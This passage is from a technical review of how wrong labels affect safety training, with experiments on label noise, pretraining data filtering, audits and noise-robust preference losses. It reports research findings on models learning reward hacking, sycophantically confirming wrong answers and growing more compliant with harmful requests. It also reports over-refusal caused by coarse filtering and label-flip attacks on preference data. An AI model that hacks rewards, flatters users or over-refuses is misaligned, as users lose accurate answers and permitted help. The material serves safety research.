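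The two entries in the "None" row should be the same, because neither condition replaced any responses. They correspond to rates of about 18.3% and 17.1%, and the 1.2-point difference is presumably ordinary variation between runs. Replacing half the responses lowered the rate by 4.4 points in one column and raised it by 5.1 in the other, changes about four times as large as that difference. Both columns also change steadily as the share of replaced responses rises. The pattern is therefore probably real, but one gap between two averages is a poor measure of how much runs vary. The test of reward hacking has only 24 tasks, and elsewhere in the paper the variation between runs is often larger than the average effect.

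Africa and Mani describe the replacements as label noise and conclude that the source of the labels matters more than their quality, but they didn't measure the quality. Neither outside model had learned to hack, so both probably wrote responses with fewer hacks than the ones they replaced. If so, the 8B model's responses were better labels for this purpose, and the improvement isn't surprising. The 70B model's responses should have helped for the same reason. Africa and Mani suggest these responses may have been too unlike the smaller model's own for it to learn from them well.

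A stronger labeller doesn't guarantee a better-trained model. It may not even agree more with existing labels, as Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with Kumar and colleagues' labels less often than GPT-4o-mini did.

Africa and Mani's results for sycophancy are more relevant to systematic errors. Models trained on examples of confirming users' correct answers to arithmetic problems went on to confirm wrong answers too. When these models were then trained on responses produced by consistency methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, fell in 72% of 160 runs. Africa and Mani propose that self-training strengthens stable bad behaviour and weakens erratic bad behaviour. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. A classifier that makes the same mistake on every similar prompt produces stable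 bad behaviour in the trained model.

This explanation is incomplete, because training on each model's most likely response, with no selection or revision, left sycophancy almost unchanged on average (−0.7 percentage points). The methods that chose among responses or revised them seem to have contributed. The effect was also concentrated in models without instruction tuning. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version.

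The same training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The average score on StrongREJECT, which scores harmful compliance from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The training data concerned arithmetic, restaurant reviews, financial advice and gameable tasks, so a developer can't assume that only errors on harmful prompts affect how a model responds to harmful prompts.

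### Random errors, systematic errors and messy text

Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning tasks give a rough idea of how much wrong labels affect a model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares wrong labels with spelling and grammar mistakes in the input. The researchers fine-tuned three older language models to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, to answer questions about a passage and to translate from English to French. The table shows their accuracy on the reviews.

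| Model | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 40% of labels flipped | 40% typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Typing and grammatical errors made almost no difference. Wrong labels lowered scores by a few points when 20% of the labels were wrong, and by much more at 40%. On the question-answering task, where a wrong label was an answer taken from another question, the two newer models each lost about 7 points at 20%.

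Some of the results are erratic. Llama-2 scored higher on reviews with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and on question answering it did much worse at 30% than at 40%. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence, but the gap between the effects of wrong labels and messy text is too large and too consistent to be due to chance. Keeping badly typed prompts does little harm as long as their labels are right.

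The flips in that study were random. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) also tested a more systematic kind of error. They trained Laya, a small model (about 395 million parameters) that chooses from a list of options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Laya doesn't write text, so it resembles a safety classifier more than a chatbot. A language model wrote all 2,818 training examples and their labels.

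In one set of runs, the researchers replaced some labels with other options chosen at random. In another run, they replaced 20% of the labels, always swapping a given option for the one earlier models were most likely to confuse with it. They tested each model on 1,065 new examples, then estimated how many correctly labelled training examples would have given the same accuracy.

| Wrong labels among 2,818 | Accuracy | Correctly labelled examples that would do as well |
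|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | Not estimated |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 1,098 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | Not estimated |
| 20%, towards the most confusable option | 79.4% | 455 |

At the same error rate, systematic errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random ones. By this estimate, a developer with 2,818 labels, 20% of them systematically wrong, would do as well with fewer than 500 correct ones. Checking a small set by hand could therefore be more useful than having a classifier label thousands more examples.

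The exact numbers are uncertain. Each noisy result comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also used the test examples to work out which options models confuse, which may have made the systematic errors look slightly worse than they are. They found no measurable loss from 10% random errors, but the uncertainty in that run is consistent with a loss of up to 1.7 points.

Random errors reduced accuracy more when there was less data. With 1,413 examples, 20% random errors cut accuracy by 5.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for the full set. If the same holds for safety data, label errors would reduce accuracy more for a rare category of harm with only a few dozen examples than for a common one with the same error rate.

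Even the systematic errors here are milder than a classifier's. The researchers fixed which wrong option each label would change to, but chose the affected examples at random. With only two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", there is one wrong option, so this would be the same as flipping labels at random. A safety classifier's mistakes, by contrast, depend on what the prompt contains. The paper on noise in fine-tuning cites a 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues, who found that the language model BERT coped with artificial label errors but did much worse with realistic ones that depend on the text.

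Wrong labels also lowered Laya's confidence. When trained on correct labels, it was overconfident, averaging about 93% confidence. With 20% random errors, its average confidence fell to about 71%, well below its accuracy. The calibration step used some of the wrong labels, which may explain part of the drop. If a safety classifier reacted the same way, a developer who trained the next version on noisy labels and kept the threshold at 0.9 would get far fewer labels from it, even if it were nearly as accurate as the old one.

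Khan and Misri had a second language model label the test examples independently, and it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. On questions with named options, the second model picked the most confusable alternative in roughly a third to a half of its disagreements, depending on the counting method. They estimate that a 3.5% error rate lowers accuracy by 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they are systematic. Small error rates of either kind did little harm to average accuracy on this task, though average accuracy can stay high even when most labels for one topic are wrong.

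### Labels that decide what to remove

Filtering pretraining data, where a harmful document that the classifier misses stays in, calls for a different threshold from safety tuning. For safety tuning, a developer can discard a prompt the classifier is unsure about. In pretraining, each document either stays or goes, so the developer has to decide what to do with the doubtful ones. Let p be the probability that a document is harmful, C_h the cost of leaving a harmful document in, and C_u the cost of removing a useful one. Removing the document is the better choice if

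p > C_u / ( C_h + C_u )

If missing a harmful document is nine times as bad as losing a useful one, the developer should remove every document with a probability of being harmful above 0.1. This assumes that the classifier is well calibrated, and guard models often aren't.

In the following invented example, a corpus has a million documents, of which 10,000 are harmful.

| Remove documents that score at least | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents left in | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
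|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 9,800 | 200 | 200,000 | 5% |

The lower threshold removes a fifth of the harmless documents, but it leaves in only one-fifteenth as many harmful ones. A precision of 5% would ruin a safety-tuning set, because 19 out of 20 refusals would be wrong. It can be acceptable for removing documents if the developer has text to spare.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested data removal using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to show much ability in areas like weapons design. They aimed to make a model ignorant of medicine without damaging its knowledge of related subjects, especially biology.

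Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. An article about hydroponic farming may mention salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the few medical words. They tested two ways of removing tokens. In the first, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the second, they also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

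At thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, token filtering did less damage to the model's ability in biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. For the largest models, replacing tokens left a model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got larger.

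The document classifier had a higher F1 (0.941) than the token classifier (0.894), though the scores aren't directly comparable because the reference labels were of different kinds. They still show that a classifier can score well on its own test and be the less effective filter.

Random label errors did much more harm in Rathi and Radford's token-filtering experiment than in ordinary fine-tuning. Their token classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped a share r of its labels at random, the error rate rose to 0.11 + 0.78r, or 18.8% when they flipped 10%. The first increases in error weakened the filter sharply, and later increases had less effect.

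The contrast with fine-tuning may arise because correct labels on similar prompts in a safety-tuning set can outweigh a random mistake. In pretraining, the model learns from whatever text the filter leaves in. If the filter misses a random tenth of the harmful text, the model still learns from that tenth, and correct labels on other text don't offset it.

Rathi and Radford argue that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer lowers the threshold and trains a large enough model. A low threshold removes nearly all the unwanted text and much of the useful text, but a large model can learn the useful material from what is left. In their experiments, filtering more aggressively did improve the trade-off between medical and other abilities as models grew. It also made every model worse overall, so a developer who lowers the threshold needs more computing power to make up the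 loss. They ran this experiment with their best classifier, so it didn't test whether the approach works with a weak one, though that is a reasonable inference.

In a separate experiment that did use weak labels, researchers trained small classifiers on limited data, had them label new text, and trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small ones at classifying tokens, but consistently less accurate at classifying documents. A developer who trains a document classifier on a weaker one's labels may therefore get a classifier that is less accurate than the weaker one.

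Filtering can also affect later safety tuning. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer general ones. After token replacement, a model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions. After document filtering, a model refused general questions nearly as often as medical ones. Filtering too coarsely may therefore contribute to over-refusal, even when no wrong label has paired a harmless prompt with a refusal.

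Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to separate subjects they had seen from subjects they hadn't. That is enough for a model to refuse a whole subject. But these models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so they would probably also struggle with pairs like the two questions about mixing cleaning products, where the right response depends on a distinction within the subject.

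In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic scored every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

Varying the threshold traded safety against usefulness, and knowledge of chemistry and biology was most at risk from an aggressive filter. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. None of the tests of harmless abilities showed a significant drop. The 0.939 threshold is specific to this classifier's scores, so another developer would have to find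 the equivalent threshold for their own classifier.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. On these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions reached an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used the small model and tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. Despite the high test scores, the two-step filter slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge compared with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic test documents. If the second step could only reverse the first step's decisions to remove documents, it may also have put harmful ones back.

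They also read samples of the documents the filter had flagged and found the kind of content they meant to remove. Reading flagged documents can reveal useful text that the filter removes by mistake, but not harmful text that it misses. Finding the missed text requires reading documents the filter let through, few of which will be harmful. In the invented corpus, a random sample of 1,000 documents left after filtering at 0.9 would include about three harmful ones.

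## Ways to correct for discarded and mislabelled examples

If safety-tuning developers check only the labels that passed the threshold, they have a similar blind spot to Chen and colleagues. They need to check a sample of the examples they kept to estimate label errors, and a sample of those they discarded to estimate how many useful examples they lost.

### Auditing the kept labels

In the invented pool of 100,000 prompts, 4,270 passed the threshold with the label "harmful". Suppose reviewers who know the policy check a random 400 of these and find that 25 are harmless. The estimated error rate is 25/400, or 6.3%, and its 95% interval is

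p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the sample size. This gives about 3.9% to 8.6%, so the full set probably contains between 165 and 370 wrong refusals. A developer who finds that too many can raise the threshold for "harmful" labels alone.

A sample of 400 is much less informative about the "harmless" labels, because only 0.28% of them are wrong. Such a sample would contain about one error on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. If the developer found no errors in 400, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, which would mean about 540 harmful prompts labelled harmless. The developer would need to review about 9,000 prompts to find 25 errors.

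Sampling by score band reduces the work. Suppose 150 of the 200 errors are among the 12,000 "harmless" labels with the lowest confidence. A sample of 1,000 from that band would contain about 12 errors, compared with about 3 in a sample of 1,000 from the whole class. To estimate the error rate for the whole class, the developer multiplies each band's error rate by the number of labels in the band, adds the results and divides by the class total. The top band still needs some reviews, because a classifier can assign high confidence to systematic mistakes. The developer can also use these hand labels to recalibrate the classifier.

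An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. The earlier dialect example added 10,000 prompts to this pool, and the classifier confidently marked 270 harmless ones as harmful. Of the 4,940 "harmful" labels in the combined pool, 10.9% are wrong, but the rate is 6.3% for standard English and 40% for dialect. A random sample of 400 of these labels would include about 54 for dialect prompts, enough to reveal such a large difference if the reviewers record the dialect. Rarer groups need separate samples because a random sample would include too few of them.

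### Auditing the discarded examples

The threshold discarded 23,530 prompts. If reviewers label a random 1,000 of them, each labelled prompt represents about 23.5 discarded ones. They would find about 246 harmful prompts, so the estimated number of harmful prompts lost is 5,800, with an interval of roughly 5,200 to 6,400. The developer kept about 4,200 harmful prompts, so coverage of the harmful class is probably between 40% and 45%. This estimate is much more precise than the one from a random 500 prompts of the original pool, which had a margin of error of 14 points.

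The 1,000 reviewed prompts can also go into the training set. If each reviewed prompt has a weight of 23.5 and each kept prompt has a weight of 1, the weighted set has roughly the same mix as the original pool, including the ambiguous cases.

Large weights make training depend heavily on a few examples. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is an example's weight. The training set would have 4,446 harmful prompts, but their effective sample size would be only about 710. One mistake by a reviewer would also count as much as 23.5 mistakes on unweighted examples. A developer may prefer smaller weights, which restore the mix only partly, or a larger sample.

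### Why reweighting the kept examples isn't enough

Reviewing takes time, so it is tempting to repair the mix by giving more weight to the examples that passed. This is called importance weighting. If c(x) is the probability that an example like x passes the threshold, its weight is

w(x) = 1 / c(x)

If half of the harmless fiction requests pass, each one that remains gets a weight of two. But if none pass, the pass rate c(x) is zero and there are no examples to weight. A confidence threshold creates such gaps, because a prompt whose confidence is 0.6 never passes a threshold of 0.9.

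A developer can still compute weights for broader groups, such as a whole class or topic. In the invented pool, a weight of about 2.4 on every kept harmful prompt brings their total weight back to 10,000. This corrects the class ratio, but the bomb prompt now counts 2.4 times as much in training, and the request to mix cleaning products to hurt a flatmate is still missing. Weighting by group works only if the examples that passed resemble the ones that didn't, but the two sets differ by design in the classifier's confidence.

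According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), many weighting methods require the training data to cover every region where the target data is common. Without that coverage, the weights can vary wildly. For cases of partial coverage, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, propose splitting a set of labelled validation examples from the target distribution into those that the training data covers and those that it doesn't. Their method uses the covered examples to weight the training data and trains directly on the others, so it needs labels from outside the region that the training data covers. If a developer has filtered by confidence, those labels have to come from the discarded prompts.

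Importance weights can also lose their effect during training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyses networks that keep training after they classify every training example correctly. As training continues, the examples closest to the decision boundary increasingly determine where it lies, and the weights have less and less influence. Fine-tuning a chatbot usually stops much earlier, so this may matter more for training the safety classifier.

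### Asking experts about confusable examples

Three-quarters of a random sample of the discarded prompts would be harmless, and many would teach the model little. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google Ads chooses examples for experts to label when it trains models to detect unsafe advertising, such as clickbait:

1. A language model with a written description of clickbait labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign.
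2. The method groups similar ads into clusters, separately for each label.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, it finds pairs of ads that are close together but have different labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the method favours pairs that cover more of the space of ads.
5. The team uses some of the expert labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to evaluate it.
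6. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

Nearest-neighbour error detection also looks for labels that conflict with those of similar texts, but an expert then decides which label is right. A pair like the two questions about mixing cleaning products would be worth reviewing. This method too can miss mistakes that the classifier makes on a whole cluster.

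Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = ( observed agreement − chance agreement ) / ( 1 − chance agreement )

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one class is rare. If two annotators each call 95% of ads benign, they will agree on 90.5% of ads by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47.

The researchers compared this method with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. They used two small Gemini models and two tasks. The expert-labelled training sets had about 400 examples for the simpler task and 250 for the more complex one.

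| Model and task | Kappa with crowdsourced labels | Kappa with expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, complex task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, complex task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The larger model agreed with the experts much better after training on the small set, while the smaller model did about as well with either set. Both models agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with one another. The training data shrank by a factor of 250 to 400. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

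Several things changed at once in this comparison. The experts' labels were better than the crowd's, whose kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the complex one. The selected examples were harder, and about 40% of them were positive, compared with 5% of the crowdsourced ones. A third group of models, trained on randomly chosen ads with expert labels, would have shown how much the selection contributed. The evaluation examples came from the same selection process, so the scores measure performance on confusable ads and probably favour models trained on such ads.

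Krause and Chang say that expert labels reliably outperform crowdsourced ones only when the experts agree with a kappa above 0.8, although results on their complex task improved with a kappa of 0.78. Agreement on many safety policies may not reach that level. For instance, people labelling the prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified agreed with a kappa of only 0.55.

This experiment trained a classifier, not a chatbot. A safety developer could use the method to improve the classifier that labels the pool, or add the expert-labelled pairs to the chatbot's training data. A few hundred examples may not be enough for the chatbot, which has to learn how to respond to a request as well as how to recognise it.

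Expert labels contain mistakes too, and a classifier trained on them will repeat those mistakes across the pool. *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (Seedat, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) screens the hand-labelled examples as well as the pseudo-labelled ones. The method records the probability q that a model gives to each example's label at successive training checkpoints, then uses the averages of q and q(1 − q) to choose which examples to keep. If q stays near 0.05, both averages are low, and the label is probably wrong. If q stays near 0.5, the average of q(1 − q) is close to its maximum of 0.25, which suggests an ambiguous example. The method improved several pseudo-labelling methods on tabular and image data. In safety data, it might remove ambiguous examples that a developer has just paid experts to label, so those examples are worth exempting.

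### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the classifier's probability, so a developer can use doubtful examples without treating a score of 0.6 as a certainty. In *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, Kurbucz (2026) calculates what a researcher loses by using hard labels to measure an effect, such as how much longer a chatbot's replies are to harmful prompts than to harmless ones.

If the scores are calibrated, the effect measured with hard labels is the true effect multiplied by

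κ = Cov(hard label, score) / Var(hard label)

This κ is unrelated to Cohen's kappa. It is the slope from regressing the score, which is the true probability of harm when the classifier is calibrated, on the hard label. If the researcher controls for other variables, such as topic, both quantities have the part that those variables predict removed first. (Kurbucz's text describes the slope the other way round, but the formula is as above.)

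Suppose a classifier gives only four scores, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, all equally common, and there are no control variables. With a cutoff of 0.5, the prompts labelled harmful have an average probability of harm of (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75, and those labelled harmless have an average of 0.25. The difference between these averages, κ, is 0.5. If replies to harmful prompts are really 100 words longer, the researcher will measure a difference of only 50 words, because a quarter of the prompts in each group belong in the other.

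If the researcher keeps only the examples with confident scores, 0.1 and 0.9, κ rises to 0.8 and the measured difference rises to 80 words. But this uses only half the data and still underestimates the true difference of 100 words. A regression on the scores themselves uses all the data and gives the correct difference on average.

Kurbucz also ran simulations with control variables that kept only the examples meeting a confidence threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.55 to 0.95, the average number of usable examples fell from 2,538 to 57. The average squared error was 9.4 times that of the soft-label method at 0.55, 1.6 times at 0.75 and 456 times at 0.95. The formula predicted the bias poorly for most of these subsets. At 0.75 it predicted a squared bias of about 0.23, but the simulated value was 0.001. Kurbucz attributes the mismatch at high thresholds to noise, but the gap at 0.75 is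 far too large for noise to explain. The formula may need adjusting when the filter changes how the control variables relate to the outcome.

Soft labels did worse than hard ones in the paper's one test on real data. Kurbucz used census records to estimate how many more years of education people with high incomes had, after controlling for age, sex and working hours. The full data gave an estimate of 2.02 years. The classifier was accurate, with κ about 0.92, so hard labels lost little. With 2,000 labelled records, the hard-label estimate was 0.16 years too low on average, and the soft-label estimate was 1.19 years too high. Kurbucz blames the difficulty of estimating how the control variables relate to the scores and to the outcome. An ordinary regression on the labelled records alone was more accurate than either method.

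The theorem applies to regression estimates, not to fine-tuned models. It is useful for questions about a dataset or a chatbot's behaviour, such as whether the chatbot refuses dialect prompts more often than other equally harmful prompts. It also requires the guard model to be calibrated within every group defined by the control variables, which may well not be the case.

The effect of a soft label depends on the kind of model being trained. A classifier trained on a soft label of 0.6 learns to give similar prompts a probability of 60%, which may be what the developer wants. Supervised fine-tuning of a chatbot needs a response to each prompt, not a probability. The developer could include both a refusal with weight 0.6 and an answer with weight 0.4, but the model would then learn to refuse similar prompts about 60% of the time when it samples its responses.

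Preference training handles a soft label better. If s is the probability that the chosen response is really the better one, the loss for a pair becomes

−[ s · log σ(βh) + (1 − s) · log σ(−βh) ]

where h again measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response. By the earlier formula for h, with 1 − s in place of w and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at about 35 for a pair with s = 0.97 and only 4 for a pair with s = 0.6, so a doubtful label moves the model much less. But a soft label doesn't help when the classifier is confidently wrong, because a soft label of 97% is almost the same as a hard one.

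### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often the labels are wrong, it is possible to adjust the loss so that training on noisy labels has the same target, on average, as training on correct ones. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes a "backward" correction, which uses the loss for both labels. With a and b again the error rates for harmful and harmless prompts, the corrected loss for a prompt labelled harmful is

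[ (1 − b) · L(harmful) − a · L(harmless) ] / ( 1 − a − b )

where L is the ordinary loss for each label. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, this is about 1.29 · L(harmful) − 0.29 · L(harmless). The subtraction cancels the average effect of the wrong labels. It also means that the corrected loss can be negative, and a model that memorises its training data may lower it indefinitely by becoming ever more certain of the given labels. The paper suggests softening the correction by assuming somewhat less noise than the developer measured.

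A "forward" correction adjusts the model's predictions instead. It uses the earlier formula for q′ to convert the predicted probability of harm into the probability that the example is labelled "harmful", then compares that probability with the noisy label.

Both corrections need accurate values of a and b, which an audit can supply. In their simplest form, they also assume these rates are the same for every prompt in a class. Both rates are so low for the kept prompts in the invented pool that the correction would hardly change the loss, even if all the wrong "harmful" labels were on questions about computer processes.

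*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) relaxes the assumption by training a second network to estimate the error rates for each example. That network learns from a subset of examples whose best label can be inferred with some confidence. The approach works if the causes of error are the same outside the subset. In safety data, the subset probably consists of blatant examples, where the classifier makes no mistakes or different ones from those it makes elsewhere.

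Another approach corrects the labels before using them. Ye and colleagues did this for labels written by language models. They used the labels of similar texts to find a few plausible alternatives for each example, then trained a second model to choose among them. Their method raised the performance of a BERT classifier by about 7% on average. It works on classification tasks and, like nearest-neighbour error detection, assumes that similar texts usually have the same label.

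### Preference losses that allow for swapped pairs

The soft-label loss for preference pairs, with the same s for all of them, is known as conservative DPO. It makes the model less certain, but it doesn't remove the bias that swapped pairs introduce. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the backward correction instead. If ε is the share of swapped pairs, their loss is

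[ (1 − ε) · L(pair as labelled) − ε · L(pair swapped) ] / ( 1 − 2ε )

On average, the corrected loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. The correction pushes the model harder towards the chosen response on every pair, including pairs whose labels are swapped. It relies on correct pairs outnumbering swapped ones, and therefore needs ε to be below one half and the same for all pairs.

According to the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, noise also increases the amount of data needed by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of pairs that are swapped. Training needs 1.6 times as much data when 10% of pairs are swapped, and 25 times as much at 40%. The theory assumes that the developer knows ε, but in practice they choose it by testing several values.

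They tested the loss by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the preference pairs swapped at random. The average reward, scored by a separate sentiment model, was 0.99 with their loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. Training on correct pairs also gave 0.99. The swaps fitted the method's assumptions exactly, but a safety classifier's errors would not.

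Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested swaps that depend on the content. They gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as response length, then swapped the labels of the pairs with the highest probabilities. Their own method, FA-DPO, trains a small model to estimate ε for each pair while the language model learns. If the estimate for a pair is above one half, training pushes the language model towards the response labelled "rejected". The table shows how often a small language model correctly ranked the responses in correctly labelled test pairs.

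| Loss | No added swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 99.2% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' loss | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

At 40%, the two corrections that assume a uniform error rate did about as well as no correction. The same was true for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on another dataset, where ordinary DPO and the two uniform corrections scored between 64% and 66%, while FA-DPO scored 79%.

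The test suits FA-DPO unusually well because Xu and colleagues created the errors from the kinds of features the method uses: length, how predictable the text is to the model, and the model's own preference between the responses. A classifier that reacts to the word "kill" makes errors that depend on meaning, and none of these features would identify them reliably. A developer could add a feature for topic, but that wouldn't help if every pair on a topic were labelled the wrong way round. Xu and colleagues' proof that the estimates of ε converge also assumes the language model already predicts the true preferences accurately.

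*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) does not assume that errors follow a pattern. It assumes only that an attacker has flipped the labels on a limited number of preference pairs, and it trims pairs from the loss to reduce the influence of the flipped ones. Its guarantees hold whichever pairs the attacker chose, so they would also cover a classifier's systematic mistakes if there are few enough of them. So far the guarantees apply only to log-linear models, which are much simpler than a fully fine-tuned language model. Trimming also removes some correct pairs, and in safety data these could include the unusual examples that the confidence threshold had already made scarce.

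### Ranking examples by their effect on safety

A developer can also judge an example by what training on it does to the model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, designed a method for companies that fine-tune a safety-tuned model on data they haven't checked. It needs a second, trusted dataset of safe responses, and it solves two problems, one inside the other:

- The inner problem is to train a model on the unchecked data, with a weight for each example.
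- The outer problem is to choose the weights so that the resulting model also fits the trusted data as well as possible.

In the full version, the method trains one copy of the model on both datasets and another only on the weighted, unchecked data. If the first copy fits an example worse than the second does, the example probably conflicts with the trusted data, so the method lowers its weight. After the ranking is finished, the developer fine-tunes a model on the highest-ranked examples.

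In their experiments, Shen and colleagues used a version that needs less memory. It keeps only the first copy and lowers an example's weight when that copy fits it badly. But an example can be hard to fit without being harmful, so this version could lower the weight of a correct answer to an unusual question.

The unchecked data combined 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples, and the researchers kept the 80% that SEAL ranked highest. GPT-4 compared each tuned model's responses with those of a model trained on all the data. On average over three test sets, tuning on SEAL's selection gave a higher win rate than tuning on a random 80%, by 8.5 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 9.7 points for Merlinite 7B.

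These gains may be larger than a safety developer would see. The trusted data came from the same source as the 90,000 ordinary instructions, so the ranking could have separated ordinary instructions from unsafe examples by style as well as by harm. The unsafe examples also made up 20% of the data, almost exactly the share the researchers removed. When both datasets were ordinary instruction data, SEAL's average win rate was 51.5%, compared with 50.8% for random selection.

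Training on less data also gave much of the safety benefit. On Merlinite, a random 20% of the examples improved the safety results by 15.2%, while the top 20% by SEAL's ranking improved them by 14.2% or 14.5%, depending on which smaller model did the ranking. SEAL did clearly better when the developer kept 80%, improving the results by 15.7% and 19.1%, compared with 5.0% for a random 80%. Training the ranker added 14 to 20 hours to the 13 hours of fine-tuning. Adding a small number of safety examples to the full dataset also worked well, and for Merlinite it slightly outperformed SEAL on one safety test.

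A developer could rank classifier-labelled safety data in the same way, but the result would depend on the trusted set. If the set has only refusals, the ranking will favour examples that teach refusal, including mistaken refusals. The trusted set also needs good answers to harmless prompts, particularly prompts that look harmful. The hand-labelled sample of discarded prompts is a good place to find such prompts.
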